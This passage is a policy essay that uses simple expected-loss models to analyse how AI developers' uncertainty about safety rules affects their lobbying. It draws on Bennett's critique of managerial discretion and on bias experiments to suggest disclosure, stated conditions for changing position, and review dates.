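Even when developers really don't know how a rule will affect them, a rule they agree on may not benefit the public. Suppose two developers each believe they have a 10% chance of causing an accident this year. An accident would cost the developer responsible $30 million in repairs and lost customers. It would cost the other developer $20 million, because the public would trust the whole industry less. Outsiders would lose $100 million, and nobody would compensate them.

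Without a rule, each developer can expect to lose

0.1 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 5

A proposed safety rule would halve both chances of an accident and cost each developer 2.4. Without the rule, each expects to lose 5 from accidents. With it, each would expect to lose 2.5 from accidents and pay 2.4 for the rule, for a total of 4.9. Both would be slightly better off, so both support the rule.

Now suppose an investigation shows that one developer's chance is 2% and the other's is 18%. Outsiders face the same danger as before, because the average is still 10%. But the safer developer now expects to lose 4.2 without the rule and 4.5 with it, so it opposes the rule. The riskier one expects to lose 5.8 without the rule and 5.3 with it, so it still supports the rule.

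| What each developer believes about itself | Cost of the rule to it | Its expected loss without the rule | Its expected loss with the rule | Its position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance, like its rival | 2.4 | 5 | 4.9 | Supports |
| 2% chance, and its rival 18% | 2.4 | 4.2 | 4.5 | Opposes |
| 18% chance, and its rival 2% | 2.4 | 5.8 | 5.3 | Supports |
| 10% chance, like its rival | 3 | 5 | 5.5 | Opposes |

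Here the safer developer opposes the safety law because it pays as much to comply as the other developer but has fewer accidents of its own to prevent. People might have guessed that the more dangerous developer would be the one to object. The veil helped in this case, because both developers supported a good rule until the safer one learned that it would lose.

The last row of the table shows where the veil fails. If the rule costs each developer 3, both oppose it because each would lose 0.5, even though neither knows which of them is safer. Outsiders would gain 10, because the rule would halve their expected loss of 20. The two developers would therefore be blocking a rule that leaves society 9 better off.

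When neither developer knows which of them will have an accident, both support the rule only if it costs each of them less than 2.5, although society gains from it at any cost below 7.5 each. This is because they still know that they are developers and that outsiders will bear most of the harm. Their ignorance could even unite them against the public. If courts started making developers pay for outsiders' losses, both would want a law to end such payments, because either might be the one that has to pay.

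Buchanan's accident law works better because almost anyone could end up on either side of an accident. To get the same result for AI, the outsiders would have to take part in the choice too. Legislators could also use liability to correct the conflict with outsiders, which the veil leaves in place. If each developer had to pay outsiders the full 100 for its own accidents, and had enough assets to do so, the rule would save each of them 7.5 behind the veil, which matches the value to society. A developer that knew it was the safer one would save 3.1, so it would support the rule even at a cost of 3.

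### Who decides when efficiency gives no clear answer?

Uncertainty about the harm and the rule creates a different problem for the market failures approach, because it leaves managers to decide what the approach requires. *Managerial Discretion, Market Failure and Democracy* (Bennett, 2022) accepts most of Heath's theory but argues that it gives managers far more discretion than it seems to. Bennett considers this undemocratic because managers' decisions can seriously affect large numbers of people who never chose them.

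Bennett uses the oil industry to show how hard the theory can be to apply. Oil producers have often acted together to keep prices high, which is normally a market failure. Burning oil also damages the climate, and users don't pay for that damage, which by itself would make the price too low. The two failures partly cancel out. If producers had decided, for ethical reasons, to stop fixing prices, Bennett thinks the result would probably have been worse.

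Heath had already answered such objections by comparing them to a medical student's habit of diagnosing exotic diseases. When firms pollute or fix prices, he wrote, it is "almost always bad". Bennett agrees that these cases are usually simple, but replies that oil, one of the world's most important industries, combines both failures.

Frontier AI may be another such case. An agreement between companies on the pace of development, which Dario Amodei has called for, would restrict competition, and customers might pay more for older models. But if the race leads developers to skip tests, the agreement could also spare outsiders a great deal of harm. A developer that lobbied for an exemption from competition law to make such an agreement could be correcting a market failure, creating one, or both. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which would be larger.

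Better measurement wouldn't settle every dispute. Bennett imagines a soft drinks company with enough market power to set its prices. Some customers regret how much they drink and would be better off if high prices discouraged them, while others are happy with their habits and want cheaper drinks. The company can't serve both groups, so it has to put one group's interests first, and Pareto efficiency doesn't determine which.

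Bennett wants managers to look for democratic guidance in such cases. They should follow the spirit of the law where it has one, because the law gives a single authoritative answer. But legislators never consider most of the detailed questions that companies face. Public debate often covers these questions, though it rarely ends in agreement. Bennett therefore expects managers to get most of their guidance from campaigners, journalists, researchers and other critics.

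He illustrates this with a vaccine against pneumonia, then the largest single cause of death among children under five. Only Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline made it, and patents protected them from cheaper copies. Under the market failures approach, drug companies' lobbying for the patent system is wrong, but that doesn't settle what they should do with their unusually large profits. They could spend more on research or reduce prices, and if they reduced prices, they would have to decide for whom.

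In 2015 the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières began a public campaign for lower vaccine prices. The poorest countries could already get a discount through an international partnership. Jordan was too rich to qualify, but it could not afford to vaccinate every child, and it had promised to include the children of Syrian refugees. After the campaign and direct negotiations, the manufacturers agreed to let non-governmental organisations buy the vaccine at the lowest global price, though the charity kept pressing for more.

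The campaign turned a vague duty into a specific request that the companies could grant. But Bennett admits that the companies gave in to pressure more than they sought guidance. The case also concerns prices. The argument is harder to apply to lobbying, because a company that lobbies is trying to influence the debate that is supposed to guide it. Bennett says that managers should take part in this debate as an audience, not as advocates for the company, and that they must at least avoid spoiling it. His example of spoiling it is companies paying for fake grassroots groups and then claiming that the public is divided.

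Lobbyists have to advocate for something, but a developer can listen to the public before deciding what its lobbyists will ask for. Public opinion can rule out some positions. In a Gallup poll, most Americans said they want AI safety rules, so a developer can hardly claim public support for having none. But the poll doesn't show whether audits should happen every six months or every year.

On technical questions, Bennett suggests that managers work out how the debate would have gone if the public had known the relevant facts. I find his proposal weakest here, because developers know many of the facts that the public lacks. An executive who imagines a well-informed public will probably assume that it agrees with him. It would be safer to publish the facts and see what people actually say.

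### Should doubt count for or against a rule?

Supporters of precaution think governments should act against a serious danger before anyone can prove how large it is. Opponents worry that a bad rule will be very hard to repeal. Both concerns are valid, and a simple example shows what the choice between acting early and waiting depends on.

Suppose a rule costs $10 million a year and is equally likely to prevent $25 million or $5 million of harm a year. Society gains $15 million a year from the rule if the harm is large and loses $5 million a year if it is small. Researchers will find out which is true after two years. The table shows the average gain over ten years.

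| Decision | Calculation | Average gain over ten years ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Never adopt the rule | | 0 |
| Adopt it now and keep it whatever happens | 10 × (½ × 15 − ½ × 5) | 50 |
| Wait two years and adopt it only if the harm is large | ½ × 8 × 15 | 60 |
| Adopt it now and repeal it after two years if the harm is small | 2 × (½ × 15 − ½ × 5) + ½ × 8 × 15 | 70 |

The best choice is to adopt the rule now and repeal it if it turns out to be a mistake. If repeal is impossible, waiting is better. This supports the worry about locking in bad rules.

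But waiting is worth $60 million only if legislators are certain to act when the evidence arrives. If they have a 50% chance of acting, waiting is worth $30 million, and even a permanent rule would be better. In this example, waiting beats the permanent rule only if legislators are more than 83% likely to act later. Since blocking a law is much easier than passing one, a developer that asks legislators to wait for evidence may in practice be asking for no law.

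Waiting also assumes that researchers can learn about the harm without the rule. A testing law might be needed to produce the evidence, in which case two years of waiting would leave legislators as uncertain as they are now.

The result also depends on the odds. If the chance of large harm were only one in four, the permanent rule would gain nothing on average, while waiting and the rule with a possible repeal would each gain $30 million. Precaution is therefore a good reason to accept some rules that may prove unnecessary, but not every rule proposed against a conceivable danger.

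A catastrophe during the two years of waiting can't be reversed, but a bad rule can also do lasting damage. For example, a rule might require one technical approach, and companies that have paid for that approach might then lobby to keep out a cheaper one. A duty to report serious incidents is much easier to repeal, since few companies would lobby to keep it. A developer can therefore reasonably ask for stronger evidence before accepting a licensing system than before accepting a reporting duty.

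A developer that calls safety rules premature because of uncertainty should apply the same reasoning to laws it wants. It can't consistently ask for a permanent shield from liability that would last regardless of what researchers discover. If nobody knows how much harm AI models will do, the shield could remove a little liability or a great deal, and future victims would bear the losses that the developer no longer had to pay for.

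### What an uncertain developer can do

A developer can start by publishing how it expects a rule to affect itself, its rivals and everyone else, with the evidence and a range for each estimate. In the two-developer example, the safer developer would have to report that the cheaper version of the rule would cost it 0.3 a year and spare outsiders 10. Legislators would then see how weak its objection was, so it is unlikely to publish the figures unless the law requires it to. If an estimate would reveal commercial secrets, the developer could give it to a regulator in confidence and publish a rougher one.

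Disclosure may not bring the two sides closer together. The students in the lawsuit experiment had the same information and still disagreed, and McAdams notes that the researchers suggested more information could even make settlement less likely. Disclosure would mainly benefit legislators and others who haven't yet taken a side.

People may do better if they have to think about how they could be wrong. In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff repeated the lawsuit experiment with 98 business students, who all knew their roles before they read the testimony. The researchers asked the students in half the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Only 4% of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. The two sides' predictions of the judge's award differed by an average of about $4,700 in those pairs and $21,800 in the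 others.

In earlier work, Babcock and colleagues had only told people about the bias, which made no difference. The participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune. Advocates may be harder to help. Spamann (2024) found that law students acting as advocates became biased after 40 minutes or less with a case, and that a simple intervention did not remove the bias. Professional lobbyists have more in common with those advocates than with business students settling their own imaginary claims, so a private list of weaknesses may not be enough.

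A developer can make the exercise harder to ignore by stating publicly what would change its position. Suppose it opposes a testing law because the test wrongly flags 20% of safe models. It could promise to support the law if independent researchers reduce that figure to 5%. Critics could ask whether 5% is reasonable and hold the developer to its promise if researchers achieve it. The promise means little if the condition is impossible to meet, or if the developer alone decides whether it has been met.

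OpenAI attributed its new support for mandatory rules to a jump in capabilities. Outsiders can check such an explanation much more easily if the company has said in advance which capabilities would lead it to support a law.

A developer that fears a bad rule will become permanent can ask for a review date instead of opposing the rule. It then has to say what happens if legislators can't agree when the date arrives. Opponents only have to block renewal if the rule expires by default, as the audits in Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have, but they have to win a repeal if it continues.

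As a rough illustration, suppose legislators in the ten-year example have a 50% chance of making the right change after two years. A rule that expires unless they renew it would gain society $40 million on average, while a rule that continues unless they repeal it would gain $60 million. Expiry does better only when the chance of large harm is below one in four. A developer that always asks for expiry, however likely large harm is, probably wants the rule to end.

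Review dates also weaken the veil of uncertainty. A developer can predict how a rule will affect it over the next three years much better than over the next thirty, so each renewal gives companies a reason to fight for whatever currently suits them. Legislators can reduce this problem by deciding, when they first pass the law, who will conduct the review, what evidence the developers must supply, and whether the reviewers may recommend stricter duties as well as looser ones. Developers should find it easier to agree on that procedure then, before they know which of them the evidence will favour.
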